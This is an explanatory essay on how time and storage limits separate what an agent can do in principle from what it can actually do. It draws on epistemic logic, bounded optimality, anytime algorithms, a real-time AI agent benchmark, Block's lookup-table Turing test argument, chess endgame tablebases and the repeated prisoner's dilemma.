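Every row has a safe route, so the British know that they could get the convoy through. But no route is safe in every row, so they don't know any particular route to be safe. Naumov and Yuan say a group has know-how only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one, and knows what the strategy is. The British meet the first two conditions but not the third.

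The Russians know where they laid the mines. Together with the British they can rule out two of the three rows, so they jointly have the know-how. Naumov and Yuan use what logicians call distributed knowledge, which is roughly what the members of a group would know if they combined their knowledge. Their definition does not require the members to have done this, so the joint know-how does not make a convoy safer if it sails before the Russian message arrives.

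### Boris and Bobby

Werner distinguishes two senses of "can" by which strategies count. An agent *objectively* can achieve an outcome if some logically possible strategy brings it about whatever the other agents do. The agent *subjectively* can achieve it if it can put together such a strategy from the smaller plans it has learned.

His example is a chess game between Boris, an average player, and Bobby, a grandmaster. Boris has a winning strategy in the objective sense, but only Bobby knows what it is, so subjectively Boris can't win. Unlike Frances's series of moves against Karpov, Boris's strategy covers every reply his opponent could make, but his win is still only a potential capability, in the wider sense.

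The subjective sense is close to what people mean when they say that Boris can't beat Bobby. But Werner admits that it doesn't distinguish the plans an agent could put together from the plans it realises it has. A player may have learned every element of a winning combination and not notice that the combination is available on the board. The definition also sets no time limit, so it doesn't determine whether Boris subjectively can win if he could work out the strategy in a month of study but not in the two hours on his clock.

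### When nothing is hidden

Boris's problem differs from Maisy's. He can see every piece on the board and knows the rules. Bobby has no further facts about the position.

In chess, there is no logical distinction between knowing that a winning strategy exists and knowing which strategy it is. That distinction requires several states that the agent can't tell apart, and in chess there is only one. Saying that each possible state has a winning strategy is then the same as saying that a single strategy wins in all of them. If Boris knew all the consequences of what he knows, he would know that he has a winning strategy and which one it is.

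A much smaller game shows how the rules alone determine the best move. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move wins at once. With three left she loses, because whatever she does, her opponent gets a pile of one or two. With four or five she wins by leaving three. The same reasoning extends to a pile of any size. Chess games can also end in a draw, but the method is the same. One starts from the finished games and gives each earlier position the best result that the player to move can reach from it.

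Boris lacks only computation, so with unlimited time and paper he could work out the best move. Maisy lacks a fact, and even with the same resources she would learn nothing more about the combination unless she could try the dial.

The difference is easy to miss because telling them the answer helps both Maisy and Boris. Telling Maisy the combination rules out nearly ten billion possibilities, but telling Boris the best move rules out no possible state of the game, because that move was already the best one in every state compatible with the rules and the board.

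Maisy's problem becomes Boris's if a plate on the safe's door gives enough information to determine the combination. Suppose the combination is a ten-digit prime number, and the plate shows a twenty-digit number that is this prime multiplied by a smaller one. If Maisy has only a pencil and a list of primes, and tries them in order, she needs more than fifty million divisions, which would take her most of a century at one a minute. An ordinary laptop would need less than a second. On Moore's definition, she can open the safe as soon as she has read the plate, with or without the laptop, because he assumes that agents draw every conclusion that follows from what they know.

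### Logical omniscience

This assumption is called logical omniscience. Daniel Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes a logically omniscient agent as one whose beliefs are closed under entailment, so it believes whatever follows from them. Two of Moore's axioms are enough to imply logical omniscience for simple sentences. The first is that everybody knows the basic laws of logic, and the second is that anyone who knows P, and knows that P implies Q, knows Q. Because the second axiom applies at every step, an agent that knows the start of a chain of reasoning also knows its conclusion, however long the chain is.

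Moore knew that people don't see everything that follows from what they know. He thought that when we can see that something follows from what a person knows, we normally assume she can see it too, unless we have reason to think otherwise. To keep his theory simple, he made the stronger assumption that agents see every consequence, and he compared this to ignoring friction in physics.

The comparison with frictionless physics is fair for his own examples. Almost anyone who has read the combination from a piece of paper will work out what to dial, so assuming that everyone does loses very little. In chess, or with the number plate on the safe, the only difficulty is the reasoning, so a theory that ignores that difficulty has nothing left to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that physicists add friction back in later, whereas many philosophers who theorise about ideal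 agents treat their results as final.

### Attempts at repair

Moore refers readers who want weaker assumptions to Kurt Konolige, who gave each agent a starting set of beliefs and some rules of deduction, which need not be complete. The agent believes whatever it can derive by those rules, so it may miss some consequences. This accounts well for someone who has never learned a certain form of argument, but it fits Boris less well. He knows the rule he needs, which is that a position is won if he can move to one that is lost for his opponent. Without that rule, he couldn't solve the game with five matches. But if he may apply it as often as he likes, he can work out the whole of chess. Unless the rules somehow include a count of how often they have been applied, the model can't represent an agent who could go on but has run out of time.

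In 1984 Hector Levesque proposed to distinguish what an agent explicitly believes from what it implicitly believes. The implicit beliefs are all the consequences of the explicit ones. To keep the explicit beliefs from growing in the same way, he replaced possible worlds with "situations", which may leave a sentence undecided or even support both it and its denial. An agent can then explicitly believe that the train leaves at nine or at ten, and that it doesn't leave at nine, without explicitly believing that it leaves at ten. (A situation that supports both "it leaves at nine" and "it doesn't leave at nine" satisfies the first two beliefs and not the third.)

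Levesque's distinction describes Boris's position rather well, since Boris explicitly believes the rules and implicitly believes that a certain move is best. But his implicit beliefs include both what he would see after a minute's thought and what he wouldn't see in a billion years. The logic doesn't distinguish between these, or represent the moment an implicit belief becomes explicit. Levesque showed that a computer can quickly check whether one explicit belief follows from another if both are in a certain standard form. However, putting a sentence into that form can make it enormously longer, so part of the work may have moved to an earlier stage.

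In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed giving each agent a set of sentences that it is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and is aware of it. This is a natural way to describe someone who overlooks a possibility because it never crosses her mind. But Boris may be staring at the winning move and wondering whether it wins. He is aware, in the ordinary sense, of the sentence "this move wins", and he implicitly believes it, so on that reading he explicitly believes it.

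Fagin and Halpern allow other readings of awareness, including that the agent can work out whether the sentence is true within some time limit. This reading gives the right answer about Boris, but someone has to find out which sentences he can settle in two hours and put them in the set by hand. The model includes the time limit but doesn't explain why he can settle some sentences within it and not others.

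In 1994, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, which gives each agent a procedure that takes a sentence and the agent's data and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows a sentence if its procedure answers "yes". If Boris looks three moves ahead, his procedure answers "don't know" for most positions. Two players with the same data can know different things because they reason differently. This comes closer to an explanation than any earlier proposal, because a better procedure can turn a potential capability into an actual one without any new facts.

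Under this definition, only the answer matters, however long it takes. A procedure that follows every line of play to the end would also answer "yes" about the winning move, so an agent that had it would count as knowing the move, even though the game would have finished long before the answer came. One can rule this out by having the procedure give up after two hours and answer "don't know". Predicting what it will have found by then requires counting its steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the number of elementary steps and the amount of memory as the usual measures of the resources a computation uses.

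### Cherniak's beliefs

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak asked what one can reasonably expect of a limited reasoner, rather than what an unlimited one would know. His best-known example is checking whether one's beliefs are consistent.

Comparing beliefs two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose someone believes that a concert is on Friday or Saturday, that it isn't on Friday, and that it isn't on Saturday. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Writing out a truth table always reveals a contradiction if there is one. The table has one row for every way of making the basic statements true or false, and the beliefs contradict each other if there is no row in which they are all true. Each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows.

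The truth table for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of 140 beliefs has 2^140 rows. A computer would have to check more than two trillion trillion rows a second to finish it in 20 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time. Cleverer methods often do much better than writing out the whole table, but nobody has found one that is known to be fast in every case.

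Here, as in chess, the agent already has all the information it needs, because the beliefs are its own and their content determines whether they are consistent. Cherniak concluded that perfect consistency is the wrong requirement, because people often have better uses for their time than looking for contradictions. He required only that an agent *sometimes* eliminate *some* of the inconsistencies in its beliefs.

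Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson have raised a difficulty for views of this kind. If Albert has contradictory beliefs, no possible world matches them all, and it becomes hard to say what he believes at all. Cherniak replied that people who fall short of ideal rationality need not be any less intelligible to us. That seems right in ordinary cases. For example, we can easily understand a man who has promised to be in two places at the same time on Saturday and hasn't noticed the conflict.

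Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that the condition is too weak. As the encyclopedia puts it, an agent that removed a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, would meet it. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences is more demanding. It uses facts about human memory to determine which information is available to a person in a given situation, and it requires more of her when more is available. Someone who is thinking about both of her Saturday promises ought to notice that they conflict. She has more of an excuse if she made one of them last spring and hasn't thought about it since.

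This is the only one of the repairs that starts from how people think, and it explains why two inferences of equal length in a logic book can differ greatly in how hard they are for a person. But even if each inference is easy, a person may not have time for all the inferences she needs. In chess, nearly every step is easy. Boris sees at a glance that if the bishop moves to a certain square, the knight can take it. He would need to work this out for every reply to every move until the end of the game, and he has only two hours on his clock.

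## How does a time limit exclude a solution?

Boris could work out the best chess move from the rules, but he has only two hours. His case is hard to represent in logics of knowledge because they describe what an agent concludes but not when it concludes it. Russell and Subramanian instead describe an agent by what it does at each moment, so a player who is still thinking when time runs out has behaved wrongly, however good the reasoning was.

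### The right output at the right moment

An *agent function* is a rule that gives the agent's action at each tick of the clock for every possible history of what it has perceived. The action can be "nothing yet". One can define an agent function without knowing how to build anything that behaves that way.

A machine M can run a certain set of programs, L_M. At each tick, M takes a program l, the current contents of its memory and whatever the agent has just perceived. It executes a limited number of instructions, then updates the memory and produces an action. Running l on M therefore fixes what the agent does after every history, which is an agent function called Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are those that some program produces:

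Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

A computable function can be infeasible on a given machine because the machine is too slow. Suppose two mail sorters each receive a letter for bin 7 at tick 0, and one routes it at tick 1 and the other at tick 4. Both compute the same function in the ordinary sense, since they return the same bin for the same address. But their agent functions differ, because at tick 1 the first outputs "bin 7" and the second outputs "nothing yet". If the next letter arrives at tick 3, the slower sorter jams. On a machine that needs four ticks to read an address, whatever program it runs, the faster sorter's function is infeasible, even though its answers are computable.

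Russell and Subramanian illustrate the gap with a standard personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program could follow the lines of play to the end of the game and then pick the best move, but this might take 10^50 times too long. If the move were due within three minutes, the program would need about 6 × 10^44 years. It would lose on time long before then, while still calculating. Although the program would play perfectly if given enough time, its agent function under tournament rules is that of a player who sits at the board without moving until she loses.

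Perfect chess is infeasible only if *every* program the computer can run is too slow or plays imperfectly, and the slowness of this one program doesn't show that. Russell and Subramanian claim that every program does fail in one of these ways, which is very plausible, but they don't prove it. Similarly, Maisy would need most of a century to test the number on her safe's plate against a list of primes with a pencil, but someone might know a quicker method.

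### Four standards of rationality

A *perfectly rational* agent always does whatever has the highest expected value, given what it has perceived. It doesn't need to know everything. A perfectly rational Maisy still wouldn't know the combination, and she would probably leave the safe shut. But she would need to complete all her reasoning instantly, which no physical agent can do except in trivial environments.

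*Calculative rationality* is a weaker standard. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it started thinking. The chess program that loses on time meets this standard.

*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the resources that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good proposed such a standard in 1971, under the name "type II" rationality. Suppose a player has three minutes for a move, and some ways of dividing that time among lines of play would lead her to choose the best move. On Russell and Subramanian's interpretation (they allow that Good may have meant something else), a metalevel rational player spends her three minutes in one of those ways. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and it can be harder than choosing the move.

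The fourth standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to programs and not to single decisions. It asks which program does best, on average, on the machine one has:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(e) · V(l, M, e), summed over every environment e in **E**

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, and p(e) is the probability of each one. V(l, M, e) is the value of what happens if M runs l in environment e, including any loss from delay. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest average value. For perfect rationality, the maximum is over all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce. Russell said in *Defining Intelligence* that a real machine "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes".

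Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify it.

The term "bounded optimality" is older than Russell and Subramanian's definition. Eric Horvitz used it in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) for a system that picks the available reasoning method with the highest expected value, after accounting for the value lost to delay. Russell and Subramanian consider every program the machine can run, including programs nobody has written, so their bounded-optimal program may be very different from any program the agent or its designer could actually use.

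### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian calculate the best program for a much simpler agent than a chess player. It has three procedures for choosing an action:

- The quick one takes 2 seconds, and its choices have an average quality of 0.2.
- The middle one takes 5 seconds, with a quality of 0.5.
- The slow one takes 7 seconds, with a quality of 0.7.

A procedure gives no answer until it finishes. The agent can run several in turn, and at the deadline it acts on the best answer it has.

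When the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If procedure i has running time t_i and quality q_i, and the deadline is t_d, this is the procedure with the highest q_i among those with t_i ≤ t_d.

If the deadline is 6 seconds, the slow procedure is excluded and the agent should use the middle one, which scores 0.5. Starting the slow procedure would score nothing. Running the quick procedure first as a precaution would score only 0.2, because the middle one would then finish at 7 seconds, too late to count. The exclusion depends on the machine, since one that was 17% faster would finish the slow procedure in time.

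When each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the procedure with the highest q_i − c·t_i. All three procedures here happen to have the same ratio, q_i/t_i = 0.1. If c is less than 0.1, the slow procedure is best, and if c is more than 0.1, none of them is worth running.

An uncertain deadline makes the choice less obvious. Suppose that it is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and that the agent runs all three procedures, quickest first. They finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. There is a 20% chance that the deadline comes before the agent has any answer. There is a 50% chance that it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the best answer is worth 0.2, and a 30% chance that it comes between 7 and 10 seconds, when the best answer is worth 0.5. The average score is

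0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.25.

The slow procedure adds nothing, since it would finish four seconds after the last possible deadline. The same calculation gives the scores for other programs:

| Procedures, in order | Finishing times (seconds) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| middle | 5 | 0.25 |
| slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| quick, middle | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
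| middle, slow | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| quick, middle, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

No arrangement scores more than 0.25, and the agent can reach that score without starting the slow procedure. The slow procedure gives the best answers of the three, but an agent that relies on it alone will have no answer 70% of the time.

The middle procedure alone does as well here as any sequence, but in other cases a sequence can do better. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could use any of 40 neural networks, the slower ones being more accurate, with letters arriving at random. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both did best overall at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7% on the same hardware. It was also much less affected by irregular arrivals. For a sorter that runs only the best single network, that extra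 7% is a potential capability in the narrower sense.

These are the best programs one can build from the given procedures. The results don't rule out a better program of some other kind, such as one that reaches a quality of 0.7 in four seconds.

### Agents that think too long

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 web and game tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. In one version, the environment froze while the model worked out its next action, and in another it kept running.

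With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks in the frozen version. When the environment kept running, they completed 14% and 24%. The frozen version tests something close to calculative rationality, because an action that would have been right when the model started thinking is still right when it finishes.

More reasoning helped all six models tested when the environment was frozen. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, for example, rose from 42% at low effort to 58% at high effort. When the environment kept running, the same change reduced its success rate from 16% to 8%. The difference is only four tasks, and one of the other models improved slightly with the change, but choosing between low and high effort is like choosing between the middle and slow procedures. If GPT-5.6 Sol can reliably complete a task at low effort but not at high effort, it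 was already fast enough for that task and only needed to think less.

In one game of Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds to move, but then kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.52 seconds over its first decision. Training may have something to do with this. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), models are usually trained to reason in environments that don't change while they are reasoning.

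Slow thinking accounts for only part of the gap. Server delays also use up time in the running version, so Tang and colleagues tried a third version in which simulated time advanced by one second for every 64 tokens (pieces of text) the model produced. Claude Opus 5 then completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%, still well below 70%. An AI judge reviewed the failures in the running version and attributed only 19% of them to the model not fitting its reasoning to the time available. Other causes included clicking errors and waiting when the model should have acted.

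### Answers that improve with time

If an agent doesn't know how much time it will have, it helps to find some answer early and then improve it. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called methods that do this *anytime algorithms*. Such a method gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answers improve in some predictable way the longer it runs. It should also be possible to suspend the method and resume it later with almost no overhead.

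Dean and Boddy's example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has less time for each object when several come close together. They point out that having the right answer too late is no better than not having it.

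A *performance profile* is a graph of the quality of a method's answer against the time at which the method is interrupted. Running the quick, middle and slow procedures in turn gives a profile of 0 until 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds, 0.5 until 14 seconds and 0.7 after that. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the average score is the area under the profile over those 10 seconds, divided by 10. This is (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, the same as before.

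A method that gives no answer until it has finished has a profile with a single step. Dean and Boddy think such methods work well when the time available hardly varies, because a designer can then choose one that finishes in that time. The conveyor belt task requires a gradual profile. If the profile also gets flatter as time passes, the robot can divide its time well by giving each moment to the object whose classification would improve most.

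A chess program that looks one move ahead, then two, then three is a simple anytime algorithm, because it has a move ready almost from the start. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) describes another, which estimates probabilities in problems such as medical diagnosis. It gives a range certain to contain the answer, and the range narrows as the algorithm runs. It breaks the problem into parts and starts with those likely to affect the answer most.

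The answer may improve for hours, but waiting reduces the benefit of acting on it. In an example in *Computational Limits*, an agent does best if it thinks for about 2.5 units of time and then acts. If it thinks for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

Horvitz gives the example of a computer that has to decide on an expensive treatment for an intensive care patient with breathing problems. The decision depends on the probability that she has a certain condition. One method estimates this probability by repeated random simulation, and another uses a simplified model that gives a rough estimate sooner but improves it less afterwards. Simulation is better while the patient is fairly stable. If her oxygen suddenly falls, the simplified model becomes better, although neither method has changed. In an even worse emergency, a stored rule may be best because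 it is available almost at once.

An agent with enough computing power can run a fast method and a slow one at the same time. *AgileThinker*, described in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), combines a language model that responds quickly with one that plans at length. In tests on three games, it outperformed agents that used only one kind of reasoning as the tasks became harder and the time limits became shorter.

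Anytime algorithms often give an agent something useful before the deadline, but they don't make the excluded solution feasible. A doctor who needs to know a probability to within one point still doesn't have it if the computer has only narrowed it to a 30-point range. Some problems, such as opening a safe, have no partial solutions. Horvitz criticizes computer scientists for usually treating a result as either a solution or worthless, but that treatment is right for a safe. If Maisy tries 700 of the 1,000 possible combinations, she has a 70% chance of opening it, but if it is still shut, she can't reach anything inside.

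### A program that contains the answer

One objection is that a time limit seems to exclude hardly anything. A robot standing in front of Maisy's safe could run a short program that just dials 448-961-5237, so Feasible(M) contains an agent function that opens the safe. Similarly, if the best move in some chess position is to take the bishop, a one-line program can make that move immediately.

The objection is correct about Feasible(M), which contains every behaviour the machine can produce in time. But the robot doesn't know the combination, so we have to score its program over all the combinations the safe might have, as with the earlier ten-digit lock.

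In an hour, at five seconds a try, a program that counts upwards opens 720 of the ten billion possible safes, and the one that dials only 448-961-5237 opens one. No program can open more than 720. After every failed try, the robot sees the same shut door, so a program that makes no random choices goes through the same list of numbers, whatever the combination is, until one works. It can try at most 720 numbers in an hour. Random choices don't help, because they only determine which list the program goes through.

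If a locksmith tells the designer the combination, the right set of environments shrinks to that one safe, and the short program becomes the best. Once the designer installs it, the robot can actually open the safe. Stored answers are legitimate when somebody knew what to store, as with the emergency rule for Horvitz's patient.

This reply doesn't work as it stands for chess. A player who can see the board and knows the rules faces just one possible position, so "take the bishop" is right in every situation she might be in, for all she knows. One has to score the program over many *different* positions, as a tournament does, and in most of them "take the bishop" is a bad move or isn't even legal. (A table of the best move for every position would always be right, but no memory could hold it.)

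Whether a solution is feasible then depends on which problems one groups with it. Sanmay Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers this one of the two main difficulties with bounded optimality. A program designed for a single game position may simply make the right move there, while one designed for tournaments has to find its moves. Das thinks one should judge an agent on the problems it would meet in real-world use. This rules out tests on a single known position but still leaves the designer a good deal of choice.

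For a single position, it seems best to accept that playing the best move is feasible. It is then a potential capability of Boris's in the narrower sense, because a one-line program that makes that move would be enough. But he doesn't have that program, and he would have to find the move to know which program he needs.

The same is true of the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. It exists, and the computer could run it today, but the owner can't play at that strength until she has it. Finding it means searching among 2^(2^26) programs, far more possibilities than Maisy's dial has. Das's second difficulty is that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is typically intractable, so bounded optimality moves the work from the agent to the designer. He suggests using the best program that anyone *knows* for the given range of problems. That is a much better guide to what people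 can actually do with the machine, although even a known program gives an agent no actual capability until somebody installs it.

### McCarthy's order of work

McCarthy had good reasons to study capability in principle first. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he divides AI into two parts. The epistemological part concerns which facts an observer is in a position to learn, how a computer's memory can represent them, and which conclusions legitimately follow from them. The heuristic part concerns how to search through the possibilities.

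One can test the first part by ignoring the time limit. If no program could reach a goal by reasoning from the facts it has, however fast it ran, then the facts are insufficient or their representation is inadequate. McCarthy thought that most of the representations then in use failed this test for general intelligence. In the 1977 draft *Epistemological Problems of Cognology*, he wrote that he had regarded such problems as major obstacles since 1958.

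The test distinguishes Maisy, who lacks a fact, from Boris, who lacks only computation. It makes sense to find out which problem an agent has before trying to speed up the search.

Russell and Subramanian object mainly to the later practice of designing programs that would get the right answer eventually, then trying to speed them up or approximate them. They believe such designs may be poor starting points for programs that have to act in time, although they say they haven't proved this. They also doubt that the field would have taken this approach if it had begun after researchers discovered that many of its problems are intractable.

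In chess, a perfect program made a million times faster would still take 10^44 times too long. If it were stopped after three minutes, it would have no useful result, because it follows each line of play to the end before turning to the next and would probably still be examining replies to the first move it considered. A program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning isn't guaranteed to find the best move, but it will have a move to play after three minutes.

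## How does a storage limit exclude a solution?

A chess program could play perfectly within three minutes a move by looking up the best move for each position, but a table of every position would need too much storage.

### What n bits can hold

A bit has two values, so a memory of n bits has at most 2^n different states. Everything the machine carries from one moment to the next has to fit in that memory, including its program, its working data, and any answers stored in advance. If two histories leave the memory in the same state, the machine can't distinguish them, so it will act the same way after both unless it then receives different input.

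Some solutions need little storage. The combination of the ten-digit lock is one of 10^10 numbers, and 2^34 is about 1.7 × 10^10, so 34 bits are enough to store it. An agent that knows seven of the digits and counts up through the 1,000 possibilities for the other three needs another ten bits to remember its place.

Suppose a locksmith's robot has to open a thousand safes with unrelated ten-digit combinations. There are 10^10,000 possible lists of combinations, or about 2^33,219. A robot with 20,000 bits of storage has only 2^20,000 states, so whatever code it uses, it can represent only a tiny fraction of the lists. But if each combination were the previous one plus seven, the robot would need to store only the first combination and a very short program.

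A storage limit excludes an outcome only if *no* program that fits would secure it, so it isn't enough to show that a table of the solution doesn't fit. The matches game, in which players take turns removing one or two matches and whoever takes the last one wins, is another example. A table of who wins from every pile of up to a million matches takes a million bits. But the player to move loses exactly when the number of matches is divisible by three, and a program that uses this rule needs almost no storage.

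### A reply to every conversation

The most famous oversized table comes from a debate about the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. A more compact version stores a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say.

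Block thought that such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", although it would reply as sensibly as a person. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

The number of possible conversations grows very quickly with their length. A string of 100 characters takes up less than two lines of print, but with 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) there are 30^100, or about 5 × 10^147, such strings. Most of them are gibberish, so Block counted sentences. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour of conversation. That gives 10^1500 hour-long conversations.

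In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) calculated how long such a machine could keep up a conversation if it used the whole universe as its memory. He assumed that it could store one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across, because storing bits more densely would create a black hole. The observable universe then holds at most about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each further character doubles the number of conversations the machine has to be ready for. There are more conversations than bits after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech at normal speed.

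Even if Shieber had underestimated the universe's storage by a factor of 10^1000, the machine would run out after about 800 words.

In any one test, a machine needs only the replies for the conversation that actually takes place, so it might pass by luck. Shieber's answer is to test it on many randomly chosen conversations. If it can handle at most half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 is less than 1 in 500, and with more tests the chance soon becomes negligible.

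A memory the size of the universe would also be uselessly slow, because a reply stored a billion light years away takes a billion years to arrive. Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, and the longest possible conversation falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds. On his figures, ten times as much storage adds only another 0.2 seconds.

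Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reached a similar conclusion by considering only the judge's first message. If that message can have up to 500 characters and consists mostly of common words, there are about 3 × 10^367 possible messages. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 of Shieber's tiny cubes, so even a table of replies to the first message wouldn't fit.

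Block had anticipated the objection that his machine is physically impossible, and replied that it only needed to be logically possible. His target was the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, and one coherent counterexample refutes a definition even if the laws of physics rule it out. Shieber accepts this but argues that in the actual universe, a machine that passes a few short tests can't be relying on a memorised table, so passing is still good evidence of intelligence.

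Block also suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answered that physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter is divided.

Both arguments can be right because they answer different questions. A logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But physical limits matter to what an agent can do, and they exclude the table. They don't exclude the conversation, since people talk sensibly for hours with brains that fit within those limits.

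### Storing the ends of chess games

McDermott points out that nobody would have to write Block's table by hand. If an ordinary program could hold a conversation, one could in principle run it in advance on every possible input and store the results. (He uses this to argue that the table might be as intelligent as the program.) The same method works for any program whose possible inputs one can list. It replaces computing at the time of use with storage and a great deal of computing beforehand.

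Chess players have done this for positions with only a few pieces left. An endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every such position. For a given set of pieces, a computer builds it backwards:

1. List every position, and mark those in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
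4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer needs the smaller tables first. It also needs tables for the endings that promotion can lead to, because a pawn that reaches the last rank becomes another piece. According to *Op1*, from the chess website Lichess, a correct table for a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn requires tables for 175 different eight-piece endings that promotions can lead to.

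Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, kings included. A commenter on Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* put their storage at only 0.3 bits per position, which comes to about 16 terabytes. The tables compress this well because long runs of positions have the same result, but compression makes lookups slower. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (2024), found that Syzygy, the usual format, was the most compact of those they compared but also the slowest to answer queries.

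| Tables | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | about 16 terabytes |
| Some with eight pieces | 5.0 × 10^14 | about 69 terabytes |
| All with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. Kirill Kryukov's count in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) gives 87,076,702,767,652 legal positions for a single eight-piece ending (king, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against king, bishop and knight). That is about a fifth as many as in all the seven-piece endings together.

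The partial eight-piece set in the table covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the computer can work out these endings without most of the other eight-piece tables. These positions make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. A player with limited storage should keep the positions most likely to come up.

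Storage is the main obstacle to completing the eight-piece tables. *Disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), posted under the name of Ronald de Man, the programmer behind Syzygy, describes a program that can compute them on a well-equipped home computer. The ending with a king and four knights against a king and two rooks took him 5 hours and 40 minutes to compute. He estimates about 12 days for each of the largest endings without pawns and perhaps a month for the largest with one pawn. There are 2,520 eight-piece endings, but people could compute many of them in parallel. He thinks the work is "quite doable" apart from storing and distributing the results, and asks who would want to host two petabytes. Lichess says the full set is not expected soon.

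A game of chess starts with 32 pieces. The number of legal positions grows more slowly with each added piece as the board fills up, but a common estimate of the total is still above 10^44. Storing 0.3 bits for each position would take at least 3 × 10^43 bits. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, that would take up more than 25,000 times the volume of the Earth.

The table would be much smaller if it left out every position that a perfect player would avoid, but identifying those positions requires knowing the perfect moves.

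The program that follows every line of play to the end, by contrast, needs very little storage, because it has to remember only the line it is examining, but it is far too slow. So perfect chess isn't feasible by calculation alone or by memory alone. Practical chess programs combine the two, searching ahead and looking up any endings they have stored. Nobody has found a combination that plays perfectly from the opening position, or proved that none exists.

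### Players who can't count to the last round

Too little storage can also exclude a simple plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

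Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds, and both know this. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing in round 99 can change that, both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two perfect reasoners therefore score 100 points each, when they could have scored 300 each by cooperating.

The result can change if each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines the machine's next state. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two states.

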